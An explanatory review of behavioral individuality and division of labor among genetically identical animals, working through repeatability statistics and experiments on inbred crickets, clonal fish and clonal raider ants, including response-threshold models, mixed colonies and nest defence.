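# Behavioral individuality and division of labor among genetically identical animals

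## Individuality and division of labor: what they are and how they are measured

Animals of one species differ in how they behave, and many of the differences last. One mouse explores more than its cage mates this week and again next month. One ant spends most days outside the nest while another stays with the larvae. Animals still differ when researchers remove nearly all variation in genes and living conditions, the two sources to which biologists usually trace such differences. Researchers have found this in fish and ants that reproduce by cloning, and in flies, worms and mice from lines so inbred that their members are almost genetically identical. In some of these species, the animals also take on different work. A similar question about how individuals come to differ now arises for AI models, since copies of one model share all their trained parameters but not their later histories.

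Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, call the two-source account the standard model. Doubts about it go back decades. Klaus Gärtner, who worked with laboratory rats, mice and cattle for more than twenty years, split embryos in two at the eight-cell stage, placed each half in a different surrogate mother and compared the resulting twins. According to the review *What makes each of us unique?*, genes and shared environment left 70 to 80 percent of the variance in body weight unexplained, and Gärtner argued for a third component. However, body weight is not behavior, and the unexplained variance need not all be chance, because the twins grew in different wombs.

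### Two definitions

Behavioral individuality means differences in behavior between individuals that persist when the same individuals are measured again. Repeated measurement is necessary because a single trial cannot distinguish a fly that prefers to turn left at a fork from one that happened to turn left. Mollá-Albaladejo and Sánchez-Alcañiz (2021), in *Behavior Individuality*, likewise reserve the term for behavior that is stable over time and exclude passing noise in the nervous system. An individual's behavior can still vary from hour to hour. Two fish differ in activity if their averages stay apart, even though each is sometimes fast and sometimes slow.

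Division of labor is a property of a group. In *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021) use the term when members of a social group differ nonrandomly in the tasks they perform and these differences persist over time. In an ant colony, the tasks include foraging, removing waste and nursing larvae.

Individuality can exist without division of labor. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put newborn fish into separate tanks and found lasting differences in how fast they swam, although no fish had a companion to share work with. Division of labor, however, requires individuality. If ten ants drew lots every morning to decide who forages, some would forage and others would nurse on any one day, but over a month every ant would do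 the same mix of work. By the definition above, the colony would have no division of labor.

That point is about definitions, not causes. The differences between ants may come first, or life in the group may produce them. In the response threshold model, ants already differ in how strong a task signal must be before they respond.

### Repeatability

The usual measure of individuality is repeatability, written R. Researchers measure each animal several times and split the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into two parts. Between-individual variance is the spread of the animals' own long-run averages. Within-individual variance is the spread of each animal's measurements around its own average, and it normally includes measurement error. Then

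R = between-individual variance / (between-individual variance + within-individual variance)

At R = 0 all the animals have the same average, and at R = 1 each animal repeats itself exactly while the animals differ from one another. If the swimming speeds of a group of fish have a between-individual variance of 3 and a within-individual variance of 7, R is 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30, so 30 percent of the variance comes from differences between fish. R is also the expected correlation between two measurements of the same animal, so at R = 0.30 one measurement only weakly predicts the next.

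A meta-analysis of 759 estimates of behavioral repeatability (R) from 114 studies found a mean of 0.37. *Indication of a personality trait in dairy calves* uses that figure to classify its own results, with R up to 0.25 as low, 0.25 to 0.50 as moderate and anything above 0.50 as high. This scale is useful, but only for estimates that researchers obtained in the same way.

To see why, let the experimenter measure each of the same fish five times, average the five readings, and treat the average as one data point. If the readings are independent, averaging divides the within-individual variance by five and leaves the between-individual variance alone:

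R of the averages = 3/(3 + 7/5) = 3/4.4 = 0.68

R has gone from moderate to high, although the fish have not changed. With fifty readings per average it would be 0.96. As the number of readings grows, R approaches 1 as long as the animals differ at all. This matters because cameras now record animals every second or every few seconds for weeks, and one study may compute R from hourly values and another from daily ones. The formula also holds only for independent readings. Two readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so averaging them removes much less noise than the formula implies.

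R also depends on the time between measurements. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, point out that over short spans each animal tends to stay under the same outside influences, which can differ between animals. A fish that is hungry this morning will still be hungry an hour later, so the effect of its hunger looks like a lasting trait. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the repeatability of the distance young cod covered while exploring an open arena was 0.80 in January and 0.56 in March over short intervals, and 0.48 and 0.36 over long intervals.

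Repeatability also depends on which variances are included in the denominator. Suppose that changes in water temperature add a further variance of 2 to the swimming speeds above. A researcher who regards temperature as a nuisance can leave this variance out and report 3/10 = 0.30, which is called an adjusted repeatability, while one who regards it as part of the animals' natural life will include it and report 3/12 = 0.25. Both choices are legitimate, but according to Nakagawa and colleagues, many published values are adjusted by accident, because standard software leaves out the variance due to variables such as temperature or sex unless the user adds it back.

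Rescaling the data can distort repeatability (R) even more. Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, simulated a trait that depended on body mass and had no other lasting difference between individuals. Dividing the trait by measured mass, a common practice in physiology, gave a typical R of 0.40, whereas analyzing the undivided trait with mass included in the statistical model gave 0.007. The same error can occur in studies of genetically identical animals, because they can still differ in size.

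Wilson concludes that a trait in a population can have several valid estimates of R, each for a slightly different question, rather than one true value, and that R alone gives no information about mechanism. In comparisons across species, an R of 0.7 from one laboratory and an R of 0.3 from another may therefore describe equally individual animals. The two numbers are comparable only when the studies use the same unit of observation, interval and denominator. Having the two variances themselves is even better.

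### Behavioral variation and specialization in ant colonies

Studies of division of labor need a colony-level measure, and Ulrich and colleagues use two. They film the ants and compute how widely each one ranges, as a proxy for work away from the nest rather than nursing. Behavioral variation is the standard deviation of that figure across a colony's ants. Specialization is how consistently the ants keep their ranking from one day to the next, measured by Spearman's rank correlation (rho).

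In a hypothetical example, six ants are ranked by the time they spend outside the nest. On the second day, each ant swaps places with a neighbor in the ranking.

| Ant | Rank on day 1 | Rank on day 2 | Difference | Difference squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

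The squared differences sum to 6. With n ants and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6)/(6 × 35) = 0.83

An unchanged ranking gives a rho of 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Rho falls slightly when neighbors in the ranking trade places and much more when the highest and lowest do. If ants A and F swapped ranks and the other four kept theirs, rho would be −0.43.

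With only six ants, chance alone can produce a high rho. Of the 720 possible orderings on the second day, 21 (about 3 percent) give a rho of 0.83 or more. One pair of days in one colony is therefore weak evidence, so Ulrich and colleagues average the correlation over consecutive days and track 120 colonies.

Both measures are needed. If six ants each spend between 10 and 15 minutes outside every day, always in the same order, they have a specialization of 1 but hardly any behavioral variation. If their times instead range from zero to ten hours and their order is reshuffled every night, they have plenty of behavioral variation but no specialization. Even when both measures are high, a correlation between consecutive days does not establish that ants keep their roles for life, because an ant could move from nursing to foraging over several weeks in steps too small to change the daily ranking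 much.

### How identical the animals are

The numerator of repeatability (R) is the variance between individuals. In the standard model, as Sweep and colleagues write it, this is the sum of genetic variance and the variance from conditions with lasting effects, such as early diet. Clones raised alike should have almost none of either, so their R should be close to zero. Whether a positive R is surprising depends on how close to zero these two variances are.

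Some species produce clones naturally. The Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish, must mate with a male of a related species to start embryos developing, but the young are clones of the mother. The clonal raider ant has no queens, and all the workers reproduce asexually. Ulrich and colleagues describe the adults of a colony as "genetically almost identical". Clones are not perfectly identical because DNA mutates in every generation. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that small genetic differences could arise even within the single clonal line of mollies they used.

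With species that do not clone themselves, breeders get near the same point by inbreeding. Each generation of matings between brothers and sisters removes roughly a fifth of the remaining places in the genome where an animal's two copies differ. The crickets that Sweep and colleagues studied came from 23 such generations, followed by about 50 generations of random mating within each line, and the estimated relatedness within a line was between 0.995 and 1. (Clones and inbred animals are not alike in every respect. A clone can carry two different versions of a gene, so long as all its sisters carry the same two, whereas inbreeding makes the two versions the same.)

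Those crickets are the most direct test of the standard model so far because, unlike clonal species, they allow researchers to compare animals with and without genetic variation. Sweep and colleagues recorded how far each cricket walked in an open arena, up to three times per animal. R was 0.41 in an outbred line and 0.15 across five inbred lines, with the uncertainty range for the inbred lines extending down to zero. Between-individual variance in the inbred crickets was about a third of that in the outbred ones. Within-individual variance was higher in the inbred crickets, which lowered their R a little further; if it had matched the outbred value, their R would have been about 0.19.

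The researchers interpret this as support for the standard model and suggest that clonal species may be a special case. Their data, which they had collected for other purposes, give fair support, but the result was uneven. Three inbred lines had close to zero between-individual variance, while two had about half as much as the outbred crickets. The researchers think the most cautious explanation is that outside crickets had bred into those two lines unnoticed. They cannot rule out that conditions differed during testing, or that some inbred lines produce more varied animals than others. Calling animals "genetically identical" therefore relies partly on an assumption about the history of their stock, which can be wrong.

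### What could make identical animals differ

Conditions are harder to equalize than genes. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, use "near-identical" to mean highly standardized, and no laboratory can honestly claim more. Five candidate sources of the remaining differences come up again and again:

- Conditions may differ in ways that nobody noticed, and Laskowski and colleagues accept that their fish may have had different experiences in the hours between birth and transfer to their tanks.
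- Mothers may give their young different amounts of nutrients or hormones, or different care, and *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that the behavior of mouse pups varied with their mothers' care in the absence of genetic diversity.
- Epigenetic marks, chemical changes that affect how active a gene is without altering its sequence, may differ between animals with the same DNA.
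- Developmental noise, meaning chance events during growth such as the exact path of a nerve fiber, may leave two animals with different brains or bodies.
- Positive feedback may enlarge a small early difference, for example if a slightly bolder animal finds more food, grows faster and becomes bolder still.

More than one of these five explanations can be true at once. Positive feedback needs an initial difference to amplify, and any of the other four could supply it. A mother's condition may affect her young through an epigenetic mark, and a study could then correctly report both. The explanations can be tested in different ways. Effects of the mother should make siblings resemble one another more than they resemble the young of other females, and positive feedback should make animals' behavior diverge as they age.

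Researchers often infer developmental noise by subtraction, as the variation that remains after they account for genes and every condition they measured. An unrecorded temperature gradient across a rack of tanks would therefore be counted as noise. The inference is much stronger when researchers can identify a physical difference, such as in brain wiring, and show that it predicts behavior. Some biologists suspect that evolution has favored variation from developmental noise as bet-hedging, the production of varied offspring so that some do well whatever the conditions.

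## Clonal raider ants: how roles appear as the group grows

In most social insects, the workers of a colony differ in age, genes or body size. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* describes a common belief among biologists that such differences create the conditions for specialization. The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, is well suited to testing this belief because experimenters can assemble colonies in which these differences are almost absent. Even in these colonies, the ants divide the work once the group is large enough.

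### The species

Clonal raider ants live in soil and leaf litter and prey on the brood of other ants. The workers are blind and, according to *Generic revision of the ant subfamily Dorylinae (Hymenoptera, Formicidae)*, rely entirely on chemical communication. *Ooceraea hainingensis sp. nov* reports that a close relative still has queens, but the clonal raider ant can no longer produce them. Each worker instead lays unfertilized eggs that develop into daughters. *Behavioural individuality determines infection risk in clonal ant colonies* (Li, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gives the relatedness of nestmates as 0.996, where 1 means genetic identity.

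The whole colony breeds in synchrony. *Clonal raider ant brain transcriptomics identifies candidate molecular mechanisms* describes a cycle that the larvae control. For about 18 days, the workers stay in the nest and lay eggs. Larvae hatch toward the end of this phase, and their presence soon suppresses the workers' ovaries and triggers brood care. The workers then spend about 16 days nursing the larvae and foraging to feed them. When the larvae pupate, foraging stops and the workers' ovaries become active again.

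This timetable is useful for experiments. Workers of one generation emerge within a day of one another, so a colony can consist entirely of ants of the same age. Because larvae create the demand for food and care, experimenters can set a colony's workload by choosing the number of larvae. However, the division between nurses and foragers is visible for only about half of the cycle, since every ant stays in the nest during the egg-laying phase.

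The bodies of these clones are similar but not identical. Ulrich and colleagues distinguish regular workers, which have two or three egg tubes in their ovaries, from larger "intercastes", which have four to six. Intercastes usually make up 3.7 to 6.3 percent of a colony.

### Colonies of one to sixteen ants

In 2010, Corina Tarnita, Martin Nowak and Edward Wilson argued that complex insect societies could evolve only if staying together was already beneficial in very small groups. According to Princeton University's *Ant-y social* (2018), Tarnita could not test this on ants because nobody had yet developed a suitable ant species for laboratory work. Yuko Ulrich, Jonathan Saragosti and colleagues, working with Tarnita, tested the idea on ants in *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour* (2018).

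The team set up colonies of clonal raider ants of the same genotype and age. According to Gizmodo, the colonies had 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 workers, with one larva per worker and the same amount of food per larva. Inside Science's *Ant Experiment May Show the Origins of the Insects’ Teamwork* (2018) reports 112 colonies, filmed by 32 cameras, while Gizmodo reports seven or eight per size, which makes 56 at most. Since 112 is twice 56, the smaller figure may describe one of two sets of colonies, but neither outlet explains the difference. The team watched the ants for roughly 40 days according to Inside Science, and for 45 according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*. Either period is a little longer than one full cycle and about an eighth of a worker's life, which lasts around a year.

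Each ant wore dots of paint that let software recognize it in the pictures. In their later study, for which they used the same tracking method, Ulrich and colleagues photographed every colony about every 400 seconds, which comes to some 216 pictures a day. They turned an ant's positions into a single number, the root-mean-square deviation:

r.m.s.d. = √( Σ[(xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)²] / F )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the ant's coordinates in picture i, x̄ and ȳ are the coordinates of its average position, and F is the number of pictures in which the software found it. Suppose an ant sits in the nest in 90 percent of the pictures and 3 centimeters away in the other 10 percent. Its r.m.s.d. is 3 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.9 centimeters. The r.m.s.d. rises to about 1.5 centimeters if the ant is away in 40 percent of the pictures, and is close to zero if it never leaves.

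An ant's r.m.s.d. is an imperfect proxy for its role. An ant that settled permanently in a far corner of the dish would have as low a value as a nurse, because r.m.s.d. measures spread around the ant's own average position, not distance from the larvae. But when the researchers in the 2018 study raised a colony's need for food, its average r.m.s.d. went up, as it should if the measure tracks foraging.

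Division of labor appeared in colonies of as few as six ants. Some ants consistently left the nest more often than others. In larger groups, the ants' ranking by how often they went out was more consistent (specialization), and the ants differed more from one another (behavioral variation).

Six is the smallest group in which the researchers found the pattern, but nothing suggests that ants start behaving differently at that size. The team did not test groups of five, and chance blurs the rankings even more in groups of four, where a random reshuffle would reproduce the previous day's exact order one day in 24.

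### The fixed-threshold model

To explain the result, the team turned to the fixed-threshold model, the simplest member of a family of models that biologists have applied to social insects since the 1990s. *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization* and the 2021 study by Ulrich and colleagues both set it out. It works in discrete time steps:

1. Every task has a stimulus, s, which stands for how badly the colony needs the work. For foraging, this could be the hunger of the larvae.
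2. In each step, the stimulus rises by a fixed demand, δ, and falls in proportion to the share of the colony that is doing the task: new s = s + δ − α × (ants on the task / all ants). The factor α is the ants' efficiency.
3. Each ant has a threshold, θ, for each task. The simulation picks these thresholds at random from a bell-shaped distribution at the start and never changes them.
4. An idle ant encounters the stimuli in random order. When it encounters one, it starts the task with probability P = s^η / (s^η + θ^η). If it starts none of the tasks, it stays idle.
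5. A working ant stops with a constant probability, τ, in each step, and it has to stop before it can take up anything else.

When the stimulus equals an ant's threshold, P is one half. The exponent η determines how sharply P changes on either side of that point. Suppose the stimulus is 10 and two ants have thresholds of 8 and 12. At η = 2, the first ant starts the task with probability 100/(100 + 64) = 0.61 and the second with probability 100/(100 + 144) = 0.41. At η = 7, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.22. A steep response therefore turns a modest difference in sensitivity into a large difference in behavior.

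However, these probabilities describe a single moment, and the ants' work changes the stimulus. If the colony keeps up with demand, the stimulus neither grows without limit nor vanishes in the long run, so its gains and losses must balance, and the share of the colony on the task must average δ/α. Ulrich and colleagues use a demand of 0.6 and an efficiency of 2 in one of their simulations, which gives a share of 30 percent.

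How the ants split this 30 percent depends on η. In a very large hypothetical colony with one task, half of the ants have a threshold of 8 and half have a threshold of 12. A working ant stops with probability τ = 0.2 per step, so a bout of work lasts five steps on average. An ant that starts with probability P per step spends P/(P + τ) of its time working. At η = 7, work matches demand when the stimulus is about 6.7. The ants with the lower threshold then work 52 percent of the time and the others 8 percent. At η = 2, the split is more even, at 38 and 22 percent.

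In both cases the stimulus settles below every ant's threshold. The sensitive ants respond early, which keeps the stimulus at a level that rarely triggers the others. No ant has to notice what any other ant is doing, remember anything or follow instructions.

### Why larger groups specialize more

Sampling alone could explain part of the effect of group size. Even if every ant had a fixed tendency to roam, unaffected by the other ants, a larger colony drawn at random would be more likely to include both an ant that roams very little and one that roams a lot. If the tendencies are normally distributed, the gap between the two most different ants averages 1.1 standard deviations in a pair, 2.5 in a group of six and 3.5 in a group of sixteen.

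But behavioral variation is measured as a standard deviation, which depends much less on the number of ants than that gap does. With the usual formula for a sample, its average is 80 percent of the true value in pairs, 95 percent in groups of six and 98 percent in groups of sixteen. Small samples also lower the measure of specialization. If an ant's behavior on consecutive days had a true correlation of 0.6, the average rank correlation would be 0.41 in pairs, 0.51 in groups of six and 0.55 in groups of sixteen. Sampling more ants would therefore raise both measures somewhat, but most of the increase would occur by six ants. It could explain only a small part of any substantial rise between six and sixteen.

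The fixed-threshold model adds a different reason, which is clearest for an ant that lives alone. With the values above, a lone ant has to work 30 percent of the time whether its threshold is 8 or 12. If it is slow to respond, the stimulus climbs until it does. Two ants with different thresholds would therefore work the same amount in separate dishes. Their workloads would differ only when they shared a task, because the less sensitive ant could then leave the work to the other.

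A pair already allows this, so why should sixteen ants specialize more than two? The answer lies in how far one ant can move the stimulus. With an efficiency of 2 and bouts of five steps, one bout removes 10 from the stimulus if the ant is alone, 5 in a pair, 1.7 in a group of six and 0.6 in a group of sixteen. In a small group the stimulus consequently jumps about, and thresholds matter less when it is far from them:

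| Stimulus (η = 7) | Chance of starting, threshold 8 | Chance of starting, threshold 12 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

In a pair, the stimulus may fall so low after a bout of foraging that neither ant would start another, or rise so high while both are busy with the larvae that either would. Which ant forages then depends mostly on which one happens to be idle. In a group of sixteen, the stimulus stays closer to the level where differences between the ants' thresholds matter, so the same ants keep responding first.

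The size of the threshold differences also matters. In one of their simulations, Ulrich and colleagues use a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean. With a mean of 10, about 95 percent of ants would have thresholds between 8 and 12, and two typical ants would differ by only about 1. That difference would be small compared with jumps of 5, but larger than jumps of 0.6.

This explanation agrees with the Princeton team's simulations, in which needs such as hunger fluctuated less as groups grew. Netz, Fawcett and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour*, using a model with different assumptions. Their simulated animals choose tasks by weighing their own competence against the group's needs, and larger groups distribute labor more accurately because chance fluctuations affect them less.

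### Steadier colonies and healthier larvae

In *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (2019), Ulrich, Kronauer and Tokita report that ants in larger colonies also lived longer and had more offspring, and that the offspring grew faster. Sixteen ants would be expected to raise more young than two, so the measure that matters for evolution is success per ant, which also rose.

The researchers think the likely reason is homeostasis, the maintenance of stable conditions in the colony. They had not set out to study it, but their model predicted that larger groups would be more stable, so they went back to their tracking data to check. They could not measure hunger, so they looked at how reliably the ants performed their tasks. Larger colonies almost never left their larvae unattended, while small ones often did.

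Larger groups would leave their larvae alone less often even if no ant had a role. Suppose each ant is outside 30 percent of the time and comes and goes independently of the others. The larvae are then alone 30 percent of the time with one ant, 9 percent with two, 0.8 percent with four and 0.07 percent with six. If one ant in a pair only nursed and the other only foraged, the larvae would never be alone. Specialization could therefore reduce the time larvae spend alone by 9 percentage points in a pair, but by only 0.07 points in a group of six. Real ants do not come and go independently, because hungry larvae can send several out at once, so specialization may be worth more than this calculation implies.

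In the team's model, too, most of the gain in homeostasis came from group size itself and a smaller part from division of labor. Christopher Tokita, who worked on the model, told Princeton University that the researchers had assumed division of labor was the key to the larger groups' success and were surprised to find it was not necessary.

Nobody tested this split on real ants. The experimenters varied group size, and division of labor increased along with it, so the data alone cannot show how well a group of sixteen unspecialized ants would have done. Jennifer Fewell, a behavioral ecologist at Arizona State University who was not involved, told Inside Science that the work shows emergent division of labor affects fitness. Her claim goes further than the experiment does. James O'Dwyer of the University of Illinois, who was also not involved, told Gizmodo he would like to know whether more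 variation in behavior, without a larger group, would also speed up the larvae's development.

The larger colonies also had more larvae. Each colony had one larva per worker, so a colony of sixteen workers had sixteen larvae and a colony of two had two. If larvae benefit from lying close to other larvae, or if their combined signals stimulate the workers more strongly, that would look like a benefit of having more workers. Daniel Kronauer, who heads the laboratory, told Gizmodo that the colonies differed only in group size and that he had not expected the larvae to grow faster. Holding the ratio constant was still a sensible choice, since it keeps the work per ant the same.

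The evolutionary conclusion is less secure than the behavioral one. Nowak regards the experiment as confirmation of the 2010 prediction that group living must bring benefits early. The clonal raider ant resembles an early society in that all workers can reproduce and do every task. However, its ancestors had queens and workers, so its simple society evolved from a more complex one, and its workers may have inherited behavior that evolved in complex colonies. Colonies in the field contain at least a dozen or so ants and often several hundred. A group of two is therefore abnormal for this species, and some of the benefit of larger groups may come from avoiding the harm of near-isolation. An experiment on a species that normally lives alone but tolerates company would be a fairer test of how group living began.

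### What the threshold model leaves open

Both halves of the team initially thought that social interactions were necessary to explain the division of labor. *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* recounts that the Princeton group set out to build a new model that included these interactions, and to use the fixed-threshold model only as a baseline. The fixed-threshold model easily reproduced the results.

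The pattern therefore does not require direct interactions between ants, although real ants may still interact directly. In the model, ants influence one another only through their work. When one ant feeds the larvae, the next ant has less hunger to respond to.

A good fit is also weak evidence for thresholds in particular, because other mechanisms can produce division of labor. In the simulations by Netz and colleagues, animals specialize even when they choose tasks based only on what the group needs. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, specialization arises because hungry animals forage and then share what they find. The successful prediction about homeostasis does not distinguish between these mechanisms either, because even ants without thresholds would leave their larvae alone less often in a larger group, as the arithmetic above shows.

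Li and colleagues' infection experiment provides evidence that the roles are real and have consequences. They exposed colonies of clonal, same-age ants to parasitic nematodes over four colony cycles, 216 days in all. In the first cycle, 90 percent of sampled foragers carried the parasite, compared with 33 percent of sampled nurses. By the third cycle every sampled ant was infected, but foragers carried an average of 71 worms and nurses 35. The worms wait outside the nest and attach to passing ants, so this gap would be hard to explain if ants changed roles every few days. The gap does not require lifelong roles, however, because an ant could pick up the extra worms in several weeks of foraging.

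Another result from the same study fits the fixed-threshold model poorly. Ants in uninfected colonies spent about 14 percent of their time outside the nest, and ants in infected colonies about 6 percent. When Li and colleagues put infected and healthy ants together, the healthy ones also dropped to 6 percent, although they never caught the parasite. In the model, if some ants forage less, hunger rises and the others should forage more. Perhaps infection lowers the colony's need for work outside. If not, the ants must affect one another in a way the model does not include.

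The model's largest gap is that it doesn't explain why clones of the same age would have different thresholds. It starts with ants that already differ and shows how a group turns small differences into roles. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* points out that the earliest version went further and assumed two groups of individuals from the start. Kronauer raised the question with Gizmodo, asking, "Where do these differences come from?" They could come from any of the sources of variation that apply to other clonal animals, from unequal feeding as larvae to developmental noise.

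The experiment also doesn't establish that thresholds are fixed. Other versions of the model include positive feedback, in which doing a task lowers an ant's threshold for it. An ant that happened to forage on the first day would then be more likely to forage on the second, so the initial differences between ants could be much smaller than the fixed-threshold model has to assume. Both versions can produce stable rankings over a few weeks. To distinguish them, researchers would have to measure the ants' sensitivity before they start working together and again afterwards, and Ulrich and colleagues describe such measurements as rare and very difficult.

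A more practical test is to mix ants known to differ, for instance in genotype or age, and compare the outcome with the model's predictions. Ulrich and colleagues did this in 2021, and the simple model failed several of the tests.

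## Clonal raider ants: mixed colonies, nest defence and brain differences

Ulrich and colleagues tested the fixed-threshold model by mixing two kinds of ant that differed in one known respect and comparing these colonies with colonies of each kind alone. The clonal raider ant suits this design because workers of different clonal lines, ages and body types can live in one functioning colony.

### Three predictions

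The team simulated the experiment with two types of ant, which differed only in their average threshold (10 for one type, 20 for the other). "Pure" colonies contained one type and "mixed" colonies contained half of each. The simulations gave three predictions:

1. Mixed colonies have more division of labor than pure ones, because their thresholds are spread more widely.
2. All colonies have the same average behavior, because slow responders have to meet the same demand as quick ones.
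3. The two types differ more when they live together than when they live apart, since only then can slow responders leave work to quick ones.

The same predictions followed when the two types differed in the spread of their thresholds instead of the average.

For the main test, the team ran four experiments with a total of 120 colonies. Two of them mixed ants of clonal lines A and B, and differed only in whether the larvae came from line A or line B. The third mixed one-month-old with three-month-old ants, and the fourth mixed regular workers with the larger intercastes. Each colony had as many larvae as workers. As before, the researchers used how widely an ant ranged (its r.m.s.d.) as a proxy for work away from the nest.

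| Experiment | Workers per colony | Colonies of each composition | Difference when apart | Effect of mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genotype, A larvae | 16 | 8 | B ranged more widely | Types became more alike |
| Genotype, B larvae | 16 | 8 | B ranged more widely | Types became more alike |
| Age | 16 | 8 | Older ants ranged more widely | No detectable effect |
| Body type | 8 | 16 | No clear difference | Types became less alike |

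The second prediction failed in the genotype and age experiments. Pure colonies of line A spent more time at the nest than pure colonies of line B, and young colonies spent more time there than old ones. No difference in thresholds can produce this result in the model.

The third prediction held only for body type. Intercastes stayed at the nest more than regular workers when the two lived together, but not clearly more when they lived apart. Ants of different genotypes instead behaved more alike in mixed colonies. The gap between old and young ants was somewhat larger in mixed colonies, as the model predicts, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.157). Eight colonies of each kind are too few to rule out a modest effect of mixing ages.

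The results only partly supported the first prediction. The team compared mixed colonies with each kind of pure colony on behavioral variation and specialization. In the age and body-type experiments, mixed colonies scored significantly higher in six of eight comparisons. In the genotype experiments, they scored significantly higher in four of eight, all of them comparisons with pure B colonies and none with pure A colonies.

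### Adding efficiency and demand

To account for these results, Ulrich and colleagues let the types differ in efficiency as well, meaning how much one working ant reduces the stimulus per time step. They also let demand vary with the genotype of the larvae, because earlier work had shown that a larva's adult size depends on the combination of its own genotype and that of the workers that raise it.

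This calculation uses the simpler model's balance condition that, on average, the share of a colony working on a task must equal demand divided by efficiency. In one published simulation, demand is 1.3 for each of two tasks. Ants with an efficiency of 2 would then need 1.3/2 = 65 percent of the colony on each task, or 130 percent in total. This is impossible because an ant does one task at a time, and in the simulation the stimuli grow without limit. Ants with an efficiency of 4.5 need only 29 percent on each task, or 58 percent in total.

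If both types work equally in a mixed colony, the average efficiency is 3.25. The colony then needs 40 percent of its ants on each task, which it can manage. The table gives the total percentage needed for both tasks, at this demand and at the lower demand the team also simulated.

| Demand per task | Pure colony, efficiency 2 | Pure colony, efficiency 4.5 | Mixed colony, equal work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
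| 1.3 | 130% (impossible) | 58% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 27% | 37% |

The types behave very differently in pure colonies but similarly in mixed ones. Ants that share a dish respond to the same stimulus, so if their thresholds are similar, they work similar amounts, even if some get more done than others. The efficient ants therefore make up for work the inefficient ones leave undone.

The higher demand also explains why, in the genotype experiments with A larvae, mixing changed the behavior of A workers more than that of B workers. Suppose that line A is the efficient type and that ants quit a task with probability 0.2 per step, as in the earlier examples. Inefficient ants in an overburdened pure colony restart work at the first opportunity, but they are still idle between bouts, so they work at most 83 percent of the time. In a mixed colony, this falls only to about 80 percent, while the efficient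 ants rise from 58 percent to about 80. At the lower demand, the inefficient ants change more, dropping from 60 percent to about 37.

With B larvae, the real ants showed no clear asymmetry. The model can also fit this result, because the two shifts are about equal at some demand between 0.6 and 1.3.

A difference in efficiency separates the types when they live apart, while a difference in thresholds separates them when they live together. So mixing makes the types converge if they differ mainly in efficiency, and diverge if they differ mainly in thresholds. To model the pattern seen with age, the team paired ants of efficiency 2 and average threshold 10 with ants of efficiency 1.5 and threshold 7.5. The second type has to work more when the types live apart because it gets less done, and works more when they live together because it responds sooner, so the gap in how much the two types work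 stays about the same.

The researchers devised this explanation after seeing the results, and it has more adjustable parameters than the model it replaced. They report that each pattern appears across a wide range of parameter values. However, their experiment did not measure efficiency. If older ants correspond to the second type above, three-month-old workers should reduce the colony's needs more slowly than one-month-old workers do. The tracking data can't test this directly, because nursing and resting ants both stay in the nest and have the same low r.m.s.d.

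Some indirect evidence suggests that the lines differ in how well they care for larvae. Piekarski, Valdés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Static allometries of caste-associated traits vary with genotype but not environment*, found that larvae were less likely to become intercastes when line B workers raised them or when they got less food. This is consistent with line B workers feeding larvae less effectively, but the study measured the larvae's bodies, not the workers' performance.

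Ulrich and colleagues also use their model to predict behavior in colonies with unequal numbers of each type. As inefficient ants replace efficient ones, average behavior should change in proportion to the number replaced in some cases, and by more or less than that in others, depending on the types' thresholds. An experiment with several ratios would test the expanded model on results the researchers had not already seen.

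Even without such a test, the experiment suggests that an ant's role depends partly on its nestmates. Line A ants ranged more widely when half their nestmates came from line B, although they had the same genes, age and upbringing as A ants in pure colonies. The expanded model produces this shift without direct interaction between ants, so it need not involve imitation.

### Nest defence

In the foraging experiments, researchers infer thresholds from a stimulus that they cannot see and that the ants keep changing. Defence can be studied more directly because the experimenter can supply the stimulus. For *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, Zimai Li, Yuko Ulrich and three coauthors set up 36 colonies of four or eight 77-day-old workers of line B, all from a single stock colony. A third of the colonies had no brood, a third had larvae and a third had pupae.

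After filming each colony undisturbed for an hour, the researchers put a dead worker of another ant species, *Tetramorium bicarinatum*, into the dish. They did this three times at one-hour intervals, using a fresh corpse each time. Because the intruder was dead, its behavior could not affect the response. In pilot trials, clonal raider ants attacked dead workers without eating them, although they do eat the brood of this species.

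The researchers counted each ant's contacts with the intruder and its attempts to sting over 20 minutes, and combined them into a defence score:

score = (stinging attempts / encounters) × log(1 + total seconds spent stinging)

The highest-scoring ant tried to sting in 13 of 18 encounters, for 629 seconds in all, which gives 13/18 × ln(630) = 4.66. Another ant met the intruder 14 times and never tried to sting it, so its score was 0.

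Ants tended to keep their rank within the colony from one trial to the next:

| Colony size | Trials 1 and 2 | Trials 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 ants | r = 0.17 (not significant) | r = 0.41 |
| 8 ants | r = 0.28 | r = 0.46 |

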